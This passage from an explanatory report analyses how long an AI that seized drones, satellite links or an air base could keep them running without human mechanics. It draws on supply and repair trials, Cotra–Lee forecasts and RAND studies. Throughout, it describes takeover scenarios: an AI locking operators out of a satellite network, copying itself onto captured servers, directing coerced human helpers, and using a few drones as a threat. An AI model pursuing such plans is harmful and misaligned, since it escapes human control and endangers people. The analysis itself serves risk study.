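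Onboard target recognition lets a drone finish an attack without a link to its operator. In the simpler version, a person picks a target on the screen and the drone follows it for the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the video. A drone that searches for its own targets depends less on the link, but its small computer can mistake a decoy or a civilian truck for a tank, and nobody is watching to correct it. Kuragina considered combining different links with more autonomous drones the most realistic replacement for Starshield in Ukraine, since an independent satellite network would take years to build.

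### Where the AI runs, and who runs the network

However capable an AI is, it can't command a weapon from a distant data centre without some kind of link. If somebody cuts the link, the AI can't command a Reaper even if the drone has a full tank.

Running the AI aboard the weapon avoids this, but the weapon's computer then limits what the AI can do. A single data-centre chip can draw 700 watts, and the largest AI models need several. A small quadcopter's battery might hold 75 watt-hours, which would power one such chip for about six minutes even with the drone on the ground. The quadcopter can run a program that recognises vehicles, but not one that plans a campaign. A Reaper has far more electrical power and space for computers, but someone would have to install them.

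The AI could also send a short order before launch or during flight and leave the rest to a simple onboard program. A 300-byte order takes one second to send over a slow radio link of 2,400 bits per second, while live video at 2 million bits per second needs a link more than 800 times faster. Drones that can act on short orders might therefore remain useful with only the sort of radio that Russian units fell back on in February 2026. Alternatively, the AI could keep a copy of itself on servers at the captured base, connected to the drones by cable or short-range radio. Its opponents would then have to jam or bomb the base, because they could no longer stop the AI by changing a setting in a satellite network.

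All of these limits apply only while people hostile to the AI control the network. In Ukraine, the forces that lost their links could not change Starlink's settings. An AI that took over the operator's systems could put its own weapons on the whitelist and leave its opponents off. The operator's staff might shut down ground stations if they noticed in time and the AI had not locked them out.

A captured satellite network would still need upkeep. Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites, each designed to last about five years, so maintaining that number takes roughly 2,200 new ones a year, or six a day. If launches stopped, coverage would decline over several years, and an unsupported fleet of aircraft would probably fail before then. Software could fail much sooner. SpaceX's engineers fixed the July 2025 software fault in two and a half hours, but an AI that had driven them out would have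 to fix the next one itself.

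## Trials of automated supply and repair

An AI that kept its data links could send orders to every weapon it held, but people would still have to fuel, arm and repair the weapons. Armed forces have spent years automating parts of this work, mostly to keep their own personnel out of danger. Their trials are the best available guide to how many of these workers an AI could already do without.

### Cargo aircraft without pilots

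In December 2011 an uncrewed K-MAX helicopter carried about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies to a US Marine outpost in Afghanistan. Kaman Aerospace had built the K-MAX for logging, and Lockheed Martin modified it so that an operator could fly it remotely or give it a destination to reach by GPS. The Marines planned a six-month trial but kept two of the helicopters in use for two and a half years, according to Helicopters Magazine's *U.S. Marines trail-blazing K-MAX returns home* (2014).

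Lockheed Martin (2014) reported a total of more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo, or about 5,000 pounds a day, which is slightly more than the weight of fuel a standard Reaper holds. The captured drone base in the earlier example used 6,000 gallons of fuel a day, or about 40,000 pounds. Delivering that much would take about 16 such helicopters working at the same average pace.

Early figures were more favorable. Less than four months into the deployment, Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2012) reported a steady six missions a day, a one-day high of 28,800 pounds and less than one hour of maintenance per flight hour. But the Arizona Daily Star counted just over 1,000 missions in the first 16 months, or about two a day, so six a day was probably the rate during a busy period. The maintenance figure may also come from a good period, since nobody seems to have published one for the whole deployment.

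The K-MAX helicopter automated the flight and the delivery, with a cargo hook that released automatically when the pallet touched the ground. Ground crews still had to prepare and attach each load, and mechanics still maintained the aircraft. In June 2013 one of the two helicopters crashed during an autonomous delivery. The Marines brought in another, but an owner with no replacement would have lost half its airlift.

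Newer aircraft need less human help in flight. AVweb's *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* describes an exercise on 19 November 2026 in which a modified Black Hawk took off and landed by itself, followed the terrain at 300 feet and checked rough landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Operators directed it from more than 45 nautical miles away. Its developer, Near Earth Autonomy, is working on a conversion that would let existing Army Black Hawks carry up to 8,000 pounds without a crew or a constant data link.

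Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that makes the Black Hawk, needed ten months to convert one into the U-Hawk, which has cargo doors in place of the cockpit. A second conversion should go faster, but an AI that had captured ordinary Black Hawks would need engineers and a workshop to fly them without pilots. The U-Hawk's progress is also unclear. The Vanguard USA's *Sikorsky's cockpitless U-Hawk enters flight test program* (2026) cites a Sikorsky executive who said in October that it had entered flight testing, but also cites a report from the same week that it had yet to fly.

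Other programmes are at a similar stage. The US Marine Corps awarded $15.5 million in April 2026 for an autonomous version of the small R66 helicopter, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). It also spent two weeks launching and landing the TRV-150C cargo drone on a ship at sea, a test that Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division's *Marines Conduct Cargo UAS Shipboard Testing* (2026) calls a proof of concept. In Airbus's demonstrations of its MQ-72C, the helicopter rerouted itself around a no-fly zone that appeared mid-flight. A human operator had supplied the original flight plan, and a safety pilot was aboard but never had to take over.

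### Why loading lags behind flying

Companies have made more progress in automating flight than loading. TechRadar's *Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away* reports that Airbus expects to fit the MQ-72C with large front doors around 2029 or 2030. The doors would help crews load and unload faster, so Airbus evidently still expects people to do this work.

Cargo that can survive a drop can be easy to unload. In July 2026, an Elroy Air drone released a 68-pound load from a low hover and a 70-pound load from 65 feet without needing anyone at the delivery points, according to Defense Daily's *Elroy Air Demonstrates Multiple Unattended Delivery Modes With Cargo Drone*. This would work for batteries or food, but a guided missile needs a gentler landing and then someone to move it to a launcher.

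To load an aircraft, a machine has to find the right item in a store, lift it without damage and secure it so that it can't shift in flight. Standard pallets make this easier. The company Stratom has developed a machine that it says will lift, load and unload the pallets used in US military transport aircraft, according to The Robot Report. AVweb's *Textron, Merlin Unveil Autonomous SkyCourier Concept* describes a cargo plane with its own loading system, but the companies have announced no flight tests or production plans for the plane. Autonomous Cessna Caravans had already flown more than 7,300 miles in a single US Air Force demonstration in the Pacific in 2025.

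### Ground robots in Ukraine

The largest body of evidence on automated supply comes from Ukraine, where drones have made it too dangerous to drive trucks near the front. Small wheeled or tracked robots now carry supplies over the last stretch and bring back the wounded. *Robots at work* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts 7,511 of these missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 in October.

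That is about 1,000 missions a day. If every mission delivered a full load of 200 to 300 kilograms, the robots would move 200 to 300 tonnes a day. A 152-millimetre artillery shell weighs over 40 kilograms, so they could carry roughly 5,000 to 7,000 shells a day, about half of what Russia fires. The real total must be smaller, because some missions are evacuations.

The robots still make a great difference to small units. Bidochko (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that one brigade raised its monthly robot deliveries from 30 tons to 300 in a year. Larger crewed vehicles bring the supplies most of the way, and the robots take over where the road becomes too dangerous.

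#### One delivery

Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows one delivery by a robot called Tarhan. Mechanics loaded it onto a trailer at their workshop, and a pickup towed it for an hour towards the front. Soldiers then stacked ammunition, water and other supplies on the robot. At the launch site they lowered the trailer and called the operator, who was dozens of kilometres away. The operator steered the robot by camera at about eight kilometres an hour, and soldiers at the far end unloaded it.

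This unit's technicians had already done much of the work. New robots arrive unfit for combat, so the technicians solder on extra radios, set up the connections, program the systems and test each machine. They work around the clock with no days off.

An AI could probably take over planning and steering. Bidochko wrote that each additional drone generally needs another operator, which limits a human army but might not limit an AI that can run many copies of itself. Each copy would still need a good link to its robot. Supply routes have grown from a few kilometres to 15 or 20, a trip can take hours, and a robot that loses its video feed may get stuck in a crater. Nobody has yet automated the soldering, the loading or the trip on the trailer at close to this scale.

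#### How reliable the robots are

Loss rates for ground robots vary widely. A company commander in Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to an attack drone. The head of a company that makes ground robots said another brigade was losing two to five a day. If that brigade ran about 40 missions a day, the number needed to carry 300 tons a month, it was losing one robot in every 8 to 20 missions, compared with one in 30 for the commander's unit.

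The monthly mission counts don't show which rate is typical, because Ukraine's system logs successful missions. In one rescue, Russian forces destroyed six robots before a seventh brought back a soldier who had been trapped near their positions for 33 days. If the system logs only successes, those seven attempts would appear as one mission.

Robots also break down for reasons other than enemy fire. A Ukrainian commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* described wheels clogged with mud, failed electronics and robots that failed on their first missions. With care between trips, a robot can be used repeatedly. The Lowy Institute cites a soldier whose unit used one robot for 18 trips in a month, or 88.5 hours of movement.

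In a more famous case, Ukrainian officers said in late 2025 that a robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) notes that it was maintained and reloaded every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. The robot reduced the number of soldiers who had to stay at the position, but the 48-hour interval is better evidence than the 45-day total of how long it could operate without help.

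### Refuelling in the air, at sea and on the ground

Refuelling suits automation because it is nearly the same every time. In the method the US Navy uses, the tanker trails a hose, and the receiving aircraft pushes a probe into the basket at the end. NASA and the American research agency DARPA first did this without a pilot's hands on the controls in 2006. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they used an F/A-18 fighter as a stand-in for a drone, and GPS and an optical tracker guided the probe into the basket.

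Turning such a test into an aircraft that a navy can use has taken much longer. A Boeing prototype of an uncrewed tanker passed fuel to a Navy fighter in 2021, which showed that the basic idea works. The version that the Navy plans to use on its aircraft carriers, the MQ-25A, first flew on 25 April 2026, a year later than planned, according to Defense Daily's *Navy’s MQ-25A Unmanned Tanker Finishes First Test Flight* (2026). That flight lasted about two hours. The aircraft is still at an early stage, and its second flight, described in Boeing's *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight* (2026), tested it with its landing gear up and down.

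Pilots on the ground sent commands to the MQ-25A on both flights, and the aircraft managed its own engine and flight controls. An AI could send such commands too. But the tanker only transports fuel, and on a carrier it will still need sailors to fill it, move it around the deck and maintain it.

DARPA has automated the receiving end of refuelling at sea. In September 2025 its crewless ship Defiant, about 180 feet long, took on water in place of fuel from another vessel, with nobody aboard Defiant, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. People on the other vessel passed the line and refuelling probe across, and DARPA kept their part close to normal practice so that existing tanker crews could learn it quickly. An AI that had only Defiant would still need a tanker with a crew willing to refuel it.

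Refuelling a parked aircraft is simpler than either of these, because the aircraft stands still and its fuel port is always in the same place. Companies have built robot arms that refuel mining trucks, and a similar arm could probably refuel a Reaper if engineers had time to set it up.

Small drones are even easier to resupply automatically. Commercial docking stations already let a quadcopter land, recharge and take off again without anyone touching it. The station needs electricity, and somebody eventually has to replace the drone's propellers and battery. If a battery lasts 400 charges and the drone recharges ten times a day, the battery will need replacing after 40 days. Drones that carry bombs also need a new bomb after each attack, which a charging station doesn't provide.

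### Rearming and the danger of mistakes

Trials of automated rearming have been much more modest. Green's *AFGSC tests munition loader defense tech to upgrade B-52 operations* describes a project to improve the hydraulic loader that airmen use to attach weapons to the B-52 bomber. The new version replaces a hand-operated wrench with a remote-controlled motor. This saves effort, but airmen still do the loading.

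The Air Force is testing a robotic loader for heavy hypersonic missiles. According to The War Zone's *The Air Force Is Testing Robotic Loaders To Mount Hypersonic Missiles*, it could help arm bombers at airfields with fewer ground crew than usual. The loader mainly does the heavy lifting, so people still have to bring the missile out of storage, prepare it, connect it to the aircraft and check that it is safe.

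Robots have less room for error with munitions than with supplies such as rations, because a dropped bomb might destroy the aircraft and kill anyone nearby. For this reason, people who handle munitions follow strict checklists, keep stores apart and limit how many weapons are in the open at once. These rules slow the introduction of robots, because engineers have to show that a new machine will almost never make a dangerous mistake. An AI might accept more risk than an air force does, since it would have no crews to lose if it had already replaced them. But an explosion could still destroy its aircraft, robots and remaining weapons.

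Weapons in standard containers are the easiest to reload. The HIMARS rocket launcher, for example, uses a sealed pod of six rockets, which it lifts aboard with its own crane. The U-Hawk's makers say it could carry one of these pods. An AI might combine the two into a largely automated supply line, although soldiers currently guide the crane, and each pod is empty after six shots.

### Inspection, diagnosis and repair

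Robots have made progress in inspection. The Air Force checks metal for cracks with a device that creates small electric currents in the metal, which cracks disturb. Maintainers usually hold the device by hand, and they must remove an aircraft's wings to reach some inner surfaces. The Air Force has tested a robotic arm called RANDE that positions the sensor more accurately and reaches into tight spaces with less disassembly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The arm can find flaws that a person would miss, but it can't repair them.

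An AI could be very useful for diagnosing faults that show up in recorded data. Modern aircraft record temperatures, pressures and fault codes, which an AI could compare with thousands of earlier failures. However, some faults leave little trace in the data. A mechanic may find a loose connector by pulling on it, or a slow leak by wiping a pipe and waiting. To do the same, an AI would need cameras and hands at the aircraft, either its own or those of a person following its instructions.

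Robots have replaced parts in a few cases. Since 2011, Dextre, a two-armed robot on the International Space Station controlled from the ground, has replaced failed electrical units. Engineers had given those units handles and simple bolts so that a robot or an astronaut in thick gloves could replace them. But designers laid out most military aircraft for human hands. A pump may sit behind two other parts, and the mechanic may have to undo a nut by feel.

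3D printers can make many brackets, covers and housings from metal or plastic, and the US Navy put a metal printer on the assault ship *Bataan* in 2022. Printing helps with simple parts that a manufacturer no longer makes. It is much less useful for aircraft canopies, radar circuits and high-speed bearings, which need special materials and careful testing. People usually have to finish and check a printed metal part before fitting it to an aircraft, and the printer itself needs metal powder, spare parts and repairs.

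Automated overhaul jobs tend to be repetitive work on parts that mechanics have already removed. According to The Robot Report, Palladyne AI completed the first phase of an Air Force contract to validate robot software for blasting the surfaces of aircraft components. The trial didn't cover the far harder work of taking an aircraft apart, deciding which parts to keep and putting it back together.

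#### Why repair is harder than delivery

If a repair takes 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it will finish without an error about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes will do better, but some mistakes, such as snapping a bolt, create another repair.

Deliveries and repairs both take many steps, but the steps in a delivery are more alike, and anyone can see whether the box arrived. A bad repair can look fine until the aircraft is in the air. Developers also can't prepare a repair robot for every fault, because aircraft of the same type corrode in different places and have different repair histories.

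A robot that could repair only some failures would still be useful. In the earlier example of 100 aircraft flying two hours a day, half the fleet was out of use after about 7 days without repair. If robots had the parts and could immediately repair a share *r* of the failures, half the fleet would be out of use after about 7 / (1 − *r*) days.

| Failures that robots can repair | Time until half the fleet is out of use |
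|---|---|
| None | 7 days |
| Half | 14 days |
| 90% | 69 days |
| 99% | Nearly 2 years |

Repairing the easier half of the faults would give the owner only one extra week. Most of the benefit comes from repairing the last few percent, which are likely to be the rare and awkward faults that are hardest for robots to fix. The parts would also run out long before two years unless the AI could get new ones. Automated tankers and cargo helicopters would leave the first row of the table at seven days no matter how good they were, because supplying fuel doesn't repair faults.

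### A ship that can go without repair

Engineers can also try to build machines that run for a long time without repair. DARPA designed Defiant with no space for people and hopes it will operate at sea for up to a year without human help. Nobody aboard can tighten a fitting or clear a blocked filter, so the agency described reliability at sea as "the new hardest problem".

A ship has room for spare machinery. As an invented example, suppose a ship has four generators, needs two to keep going, and each has an 80 percent chance of lasting the year. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two survive is about 97 percent. But dirty fuel or a software fault could stop all four at once.

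Defiant's only voyage with a published duration lasted five days, about one seventieth of its one-year design goal. On that voyage, in September 2025, it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles down the American west coast, and it covered about another 1,000 later that month. Engineers then spent the winter modifying it to improve its reliability. It returned to sea in February 2026, and in late March DARPA was running final acceptance trials of its improved navigation and machinery software.

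Work on the ship's power supply continues. In May the Navy picked Defiant as a candidate for trials of four low-maintenance generators, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core Sea* (2026). In November the company Arc announced that it would supply an electrical system that can detect some faults and recover from them automatically. The system would also let people start the high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to require a technician. Arc's announcement, in Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), gives the ship's endurance as up to 90 days rather than a year. The shorter figure may describe a typical mission, but both far exceed what the published voyages have shown.

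Earlier automation at sea is a reason for caution. The US Navy tried to run ships with fewer sailors by automating more of their work. GAO found that when the automated systems did not work as planned, maintenance costs rose sharply, and the Navy eventually put sailors back on the ships. An earlier crewless vessel, Sea Hunter, sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back, but people from an escort ship briefly boarded it to check the propulsion.

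Defiant is nonetheless a more promising design for an AI than any captured aircraft, because it stays afloat if an engine stops and can carry more spare equipment. DARPA also designed it so that small yards that service tugs and yachts could maintain it. An AI would eventually have to find such a yard, but perhaps only a few times a year.

### Machines made to be thrown away

A cheaper approach is to let machines break and replace them. Ukraine has largely done this with its ground robots. Bidochko explained that armour would make the robots heavier, hotter and more expensive, so the army mostly accepts higher losses to keep them mobile and quick to replace. A Ukrainian operator told Frontliner that losing a robot costs the state about a fiftieth as much as losing an armoured vehicle, its equipment and two soldiers.

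An AI with a stock of disposable robots could do without some of its mechanics, but it would use up the stock faster. At one loss in 30 missions, each robot completes about 30 missions on average, so 1,000 robots could complete about 30,000, roughly what the whole Ukrainian army did in October. If each robot also needed a repair every ten missions and never got it, the loss rate would rise to 1/30 + 1/10, or about one in 7.5. The 1,000 robots would then complete 7,500 missions, enough for about a week at Ukraine's pace. The repair interval is invented, but skipping repairs always increases losses in this way.

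To keep operating, the AI would need new machines as fast as the old ones failed. Ukraine had contracted for more than 22,000 ground robots by the middle of 2026, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). More than 200 Ukrainian companies supply them. Using disposable machines therefore means depending on factories, their workers and the makers of motors, batteries and chips instead of on mechanics near the front.

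That exchange could favour an AI in one respect, because factory work is more repetitive than repair and robots already do a lot of it. But the factory's own machines also break down, and someone has to repair them. A factory is also a large fixed target, whereas mechanics can work in a barn.

New machines are not always ready for use either. Frontliner's technicians had to modify each robot before its first mission, and Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) lists incompatible models and shortages of spare parts among the problems Ukraine still has to solve. Even an army that can tolerate losing robots evidently finds them worth repairing.

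Disposable design works best for small, cheap machines that can do one useful thing. A quadcopter that crashes into its target needs no overhaul. No one could run a fleet of fighters or tankers this way, because each takes too long to build and requires too many scarce parts.

### Where an unsupported force would still stop

A captured Reaper base with good data links and plenty of fuel and missiles, but no people, would stop operating within about a day because nobody could refuel or rearm the aircraft. Current engineering could in principle automate both jobs. An AI that had prepared for months might have installed a fuelling arm and some kind of loader, but one that had just seized the base would have neither.

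Even if the AI solved both problems, breakdowns would stop most of the fleet within weeks, and there is no comparable machine to install for repairs. None of these trials had robots find an unexpected fault in an ordinary military aircraft, replace the part and return the aircraft to service without people. An AI that kept even a few dozen willing mechanics would be in a much stronger position than one that had every cargo drone and tanker now in testing but no mechanics. It could direct the mechanics while machines did the driving and flying, much as Ukraine's robot units already divide the work.

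Vessels and simple drones would last longer. A ship like Defiant might operate for weeks without help, though a tanker crew would have to refuel it. Small drones at charging stations could keep watching an area until their batteries or propellers wore out. Missiles already in their launchers would need no robots for the first salvo, but people would have to reload the launchers.

A repair trial could change this judgement substantially, whereas more impressive flights by cargo helicopters would not. In such a trial, robots might maintain ten drones of an existing type for 30 days without anyone touching the aircraft, with each drone flying 20 hours a day and having a grounding failure about once a day. The robots would face up to 300 real faults, enough to include some their designers had not expected. If they repaired 97 percent of the faults, only about four of the ten drones would still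 be flying at the end, compared with eight or nine if they repaired 99.5 percent. At the higher rate, the claim that seized aircraft fail soon after their mechanics leave would no longer hold for that type, at least until the spare parts ran out.

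## Expert estimates of when machines could maintain themselves

Nobody has run such a repair trial, so any date for when robots could replace mechanics is a forecast. The most detailed public forecasts estimate when machines could run a whole industrial economy with no humans alive, a far harder task than keeping ten drones in the air.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), she wrote that this might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

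In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra later debated that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

### What the machines would have to do

Cotra wrote that the AIs would have to keep repairing their power supply, their chips and the buildings that house them just to keep running, probably with swarms of robots. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations to run them.

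An AI capable of all this would still fail Cotra's test if people were doing the maintenance when they died, because the robots would not be in place. She guesses that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because AI companies already automate whatever they can.

Lee doubts that the gap between a technology working and becoming widespread is short, because he has been wrong about one before. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, though he suspected repair work and thin profits. Similarly, Waymo's driverless taxis now work, but the company still needs years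 to build vehicles and win regulators' approval.

Waymo is a better guide to chipmaking than lunch delivery is, because its owner, Alphabet, could afford to spend heavily. Removing a bottleneck in chipmaking would be worth far more than automating lunch delivery. Lee recalled that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years earlier, and that nobody could predict how long the last 1 percent would take. Aircraft repair has the same difficulty, because repairs for rare faults take the longest to automate.

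### Hands and brains

As Cotra understands it, companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. She suspects the main problem is the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could make many existing robots useful almost at once.

Lee thinks robots' bodies fall short too, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot because they have no sensors to record what a hand feels. She also gave a common reply, that robots could use other sensors instead, as self-driving cars use radar and laser scanners to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

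Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. That would do little for an AI with captured fighter jets, whose pumps and connectors are already fixed in place, but it could help an AI that designs its own drones.

### Robots that wear out

A human body can work for decades. Lee contrasted this with a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The number of robots that factories must make each year is the number at work divided by the working life in years, so short lives are very costly at scale:

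| Working life of each robot | New robots needed each year to keep 10 million at work |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million |
| 1 year | 10 million |
| 1 week | 520 million |

Cotra asked whether one should simply extrapolate if everyone agreed the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it has started. If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, factories would have made 10 million in total after about 10 years, 100 million after 13 and a billion after nearly 17. Cotra spoke of needing millions of bodies, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. On these assumptions, their disagreement about scale explains only about seven of the 40 or more years between their medians. Most of the rest must come from disagreement about when robots will be good and durable enough to count toward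 these totals.

Purchase price looks like a smaller obstacle. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* notes that Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500. It calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. But a robot that breaks down every week saves only about $5,000 between breakdowns, so it never pays for itself if each repair costs more than that.

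An AI holding an air base would not need to make a profit. Lee said that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke down once a week, by repairing or replacing them. Only 78 airmen maintained Reapers at Kandahar, and filling their jobs with robots that each lasted a week would take about 4,000 robots a year, which is within the range of current production. The AI would have to obtain the robots without anyone stopping the deliveries, and they would need skills that today's robots lack.

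### Knowledge nobody wrote down

Lee also imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep one particular machine working.

Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on this kind of knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that future AIs may learn well enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure about the profit, since a factory that replaced its workers would save their salaries but might not make chips any faster. Cotra replied that the money would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips, can't keep up with demand.

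Her first answer is weaker for weapons than for chips. The market for a robot that can replace an F-35 canopy is small, and much of the data belongs to contractors. Trial and error can also damage aircraft. An AI with 20 captured Reapers would have few to spare for crashes while its robots learned, though the robots could practise on the grounded ones first.

### People who follow an AI's instructions

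An AI would need less from robots if it still had people to work for it. Cotra proposed a weaker milestone, in which perhaps a thousand people with no special skills sustain a population of AIs. The people wear cameras and earpieces, and the AIs tell them what to do. Lee agreed that an AI might be able to direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

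Lee and Cotra disagreed about how many people would be needed. Lee first said tens of millions, then said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra pictured millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with people needed only for marginal tasks, and thought thousands of people might be enough.

Lee's objection was mostly about geography. If the AIs need a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the work that the robots can't. The number of people needed then depends on the number of sites, and hardly at all on how much of the work the robots do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50,000 mines, power stations, ports and factories each need one person present at all times, and that filling one post around the clock takes five people. That makes 250,000 people, even if each is idle most of the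 day. To get by with only thousands of people, the AIs would need robots reliable enough to leave nearly all of those sites unstaffed.

Cotra guessed that today's AIs need tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. She wants somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how the number shrinks. The number matters for takeover because an AI that needs only a few thousand people could rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers.

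Other writers also expect a stage of this kind. *The industrial explosion* argues that people working under AI direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated robot factories could then double about once a year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same sequence in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. In the earlier example, an AI base starts with one hundredth of its opponents' industry. If the base doubled its industry every year and its opponents still doubled theirs every four years, it would catch up in about nine years instead of 27. That is still far longer than captured aircraft would last in heavy use, and the base would depend on its human workers for the first part of that time.

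A drone base is far easier to staff than an economy because it is a single site that needs dozens of people, but those people are trained mechanics. It is uncertain whether an AI could talk an untrained person through an engine repair by earpiece. The American inspector general doubted that video advice would be enough even for Afghan mechanics who had some training.

### Research first, production later

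Cotra has since set out a finer scale. Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, defines three thresholds for any sector of the economy by asking what would happen if people stopped working in it:

| Threshold | What it means |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output collapses but machines still produce something |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the people left |

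Farming has not reached adequacy despite centuries of machinery, because tractors would stand idle without people. Chess has passed supremacy, because a human partner does not improve a computer's play.

Cotra applied the scale separately to AI research and AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AIs. She thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would probably reach it in the next couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. She expected the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, after which automating production would mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

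On this path there would be a period in which AIs did research better than any person while people still kept the power stations running. An AI that seized weapons during that period could be very good at planning and still be unable to maintain them. The length of the period depends largely on the answers to Lee's questions about hands and durability. AI researchers might design a better hand quickly, but somebody would still have to build it and test how long it lasted.

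By the same scale, a Reaper base today is below adequacy, because without people its flights would stop within about a day. A base could be dangerous before it reached parity. If robots could keep only two of 20 Reapers flying, output would be down by 90 percent. Two armed drones would be of little use in a war, but they might be enough for a threat.

### What RAND found about survival without people

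A 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, approached AI's dependence on people by asking whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

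RAND researchers examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate, but not whether it would try. They judged that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but they couldn't rule out extinction through disease. They found that climate change could in principle cause extinction, though The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

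In every scenario the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer said it would need the last because some people would survive the first catastrophe, and the AI would have to act again after society had begun to collapse. The study concluded that in the disease scenario, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

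This is a judgement about a scenario, not a measurement of how long a data centre would run without staff. It is also about today's infrastructure, so it would no longer hold if Cotra's forecast came true.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objected that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered. This supports the point that a threat can work with little force. But Germany also had an army in the country with its own supplies, and Dutch workers who kept the power stations and railways going during the occupation, and an AI in its position would have needed both.

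A separate RAND study, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), examined how a government might respond while its people are still alive. In an exercise run four times, participants played senior American officials facing uncontrolled AI agents. The agents had spread through the world's computers and taken over robots, drones, and water and power systems. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for essential services, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. The exercise was used to find out what officials would want, so it can't show how long the AI's machines would have lasted.

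### Power for the AI itself

An AI that loses its computers also loses its weapons, unless the weapons can operate without it. How serious this is depends on how much computing the AI needs at the time.

A server with eight data-centre chips, each drawing 700 watts, might use 10 kilowatts including its other parts and cooling. A diesel generator gets roughly 13 kilowatt-hours from a gallon of fuel, so the server would need about 18 gallons a day. The drone base in the earlier example used 6,000 gallons a day for its Reapers, so one server would add almost nothing. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts would need about 185,000 gallons a day, and the base's stock of 60,000 gallons would run it for about eight hours.

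A small copy of the AI could therefore run a captured base until the base's fuel was nearly gone. That copy might not be the most capable version, and it could not do the research or run the millions of copies that Cotra's route to automated production needs. For those, the AI would depend on the grid and the people who operate it.

The chips could outlast the aircraft by decades, as in the earlier thought experiment with solar panels, though cooling pumps and electrical equipment would probably fail before the chips do. The panels would also let the AI run without the grid, but only if it used very little power.

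If hostile people are nearby, the data centre running the AI may be more vulnerable than the weapons. They can disconnect it from the grid in minutes once they know which one it is, whereas a fleet of aircraft takes weeks to wear out. Backup generators would then power it only until their fuel ran out. An AI could protect itself by keeping copies in many places, but each copy would need someone to supply its electricity, knowingly or not.

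### Dates on a calendar and time after a seizure

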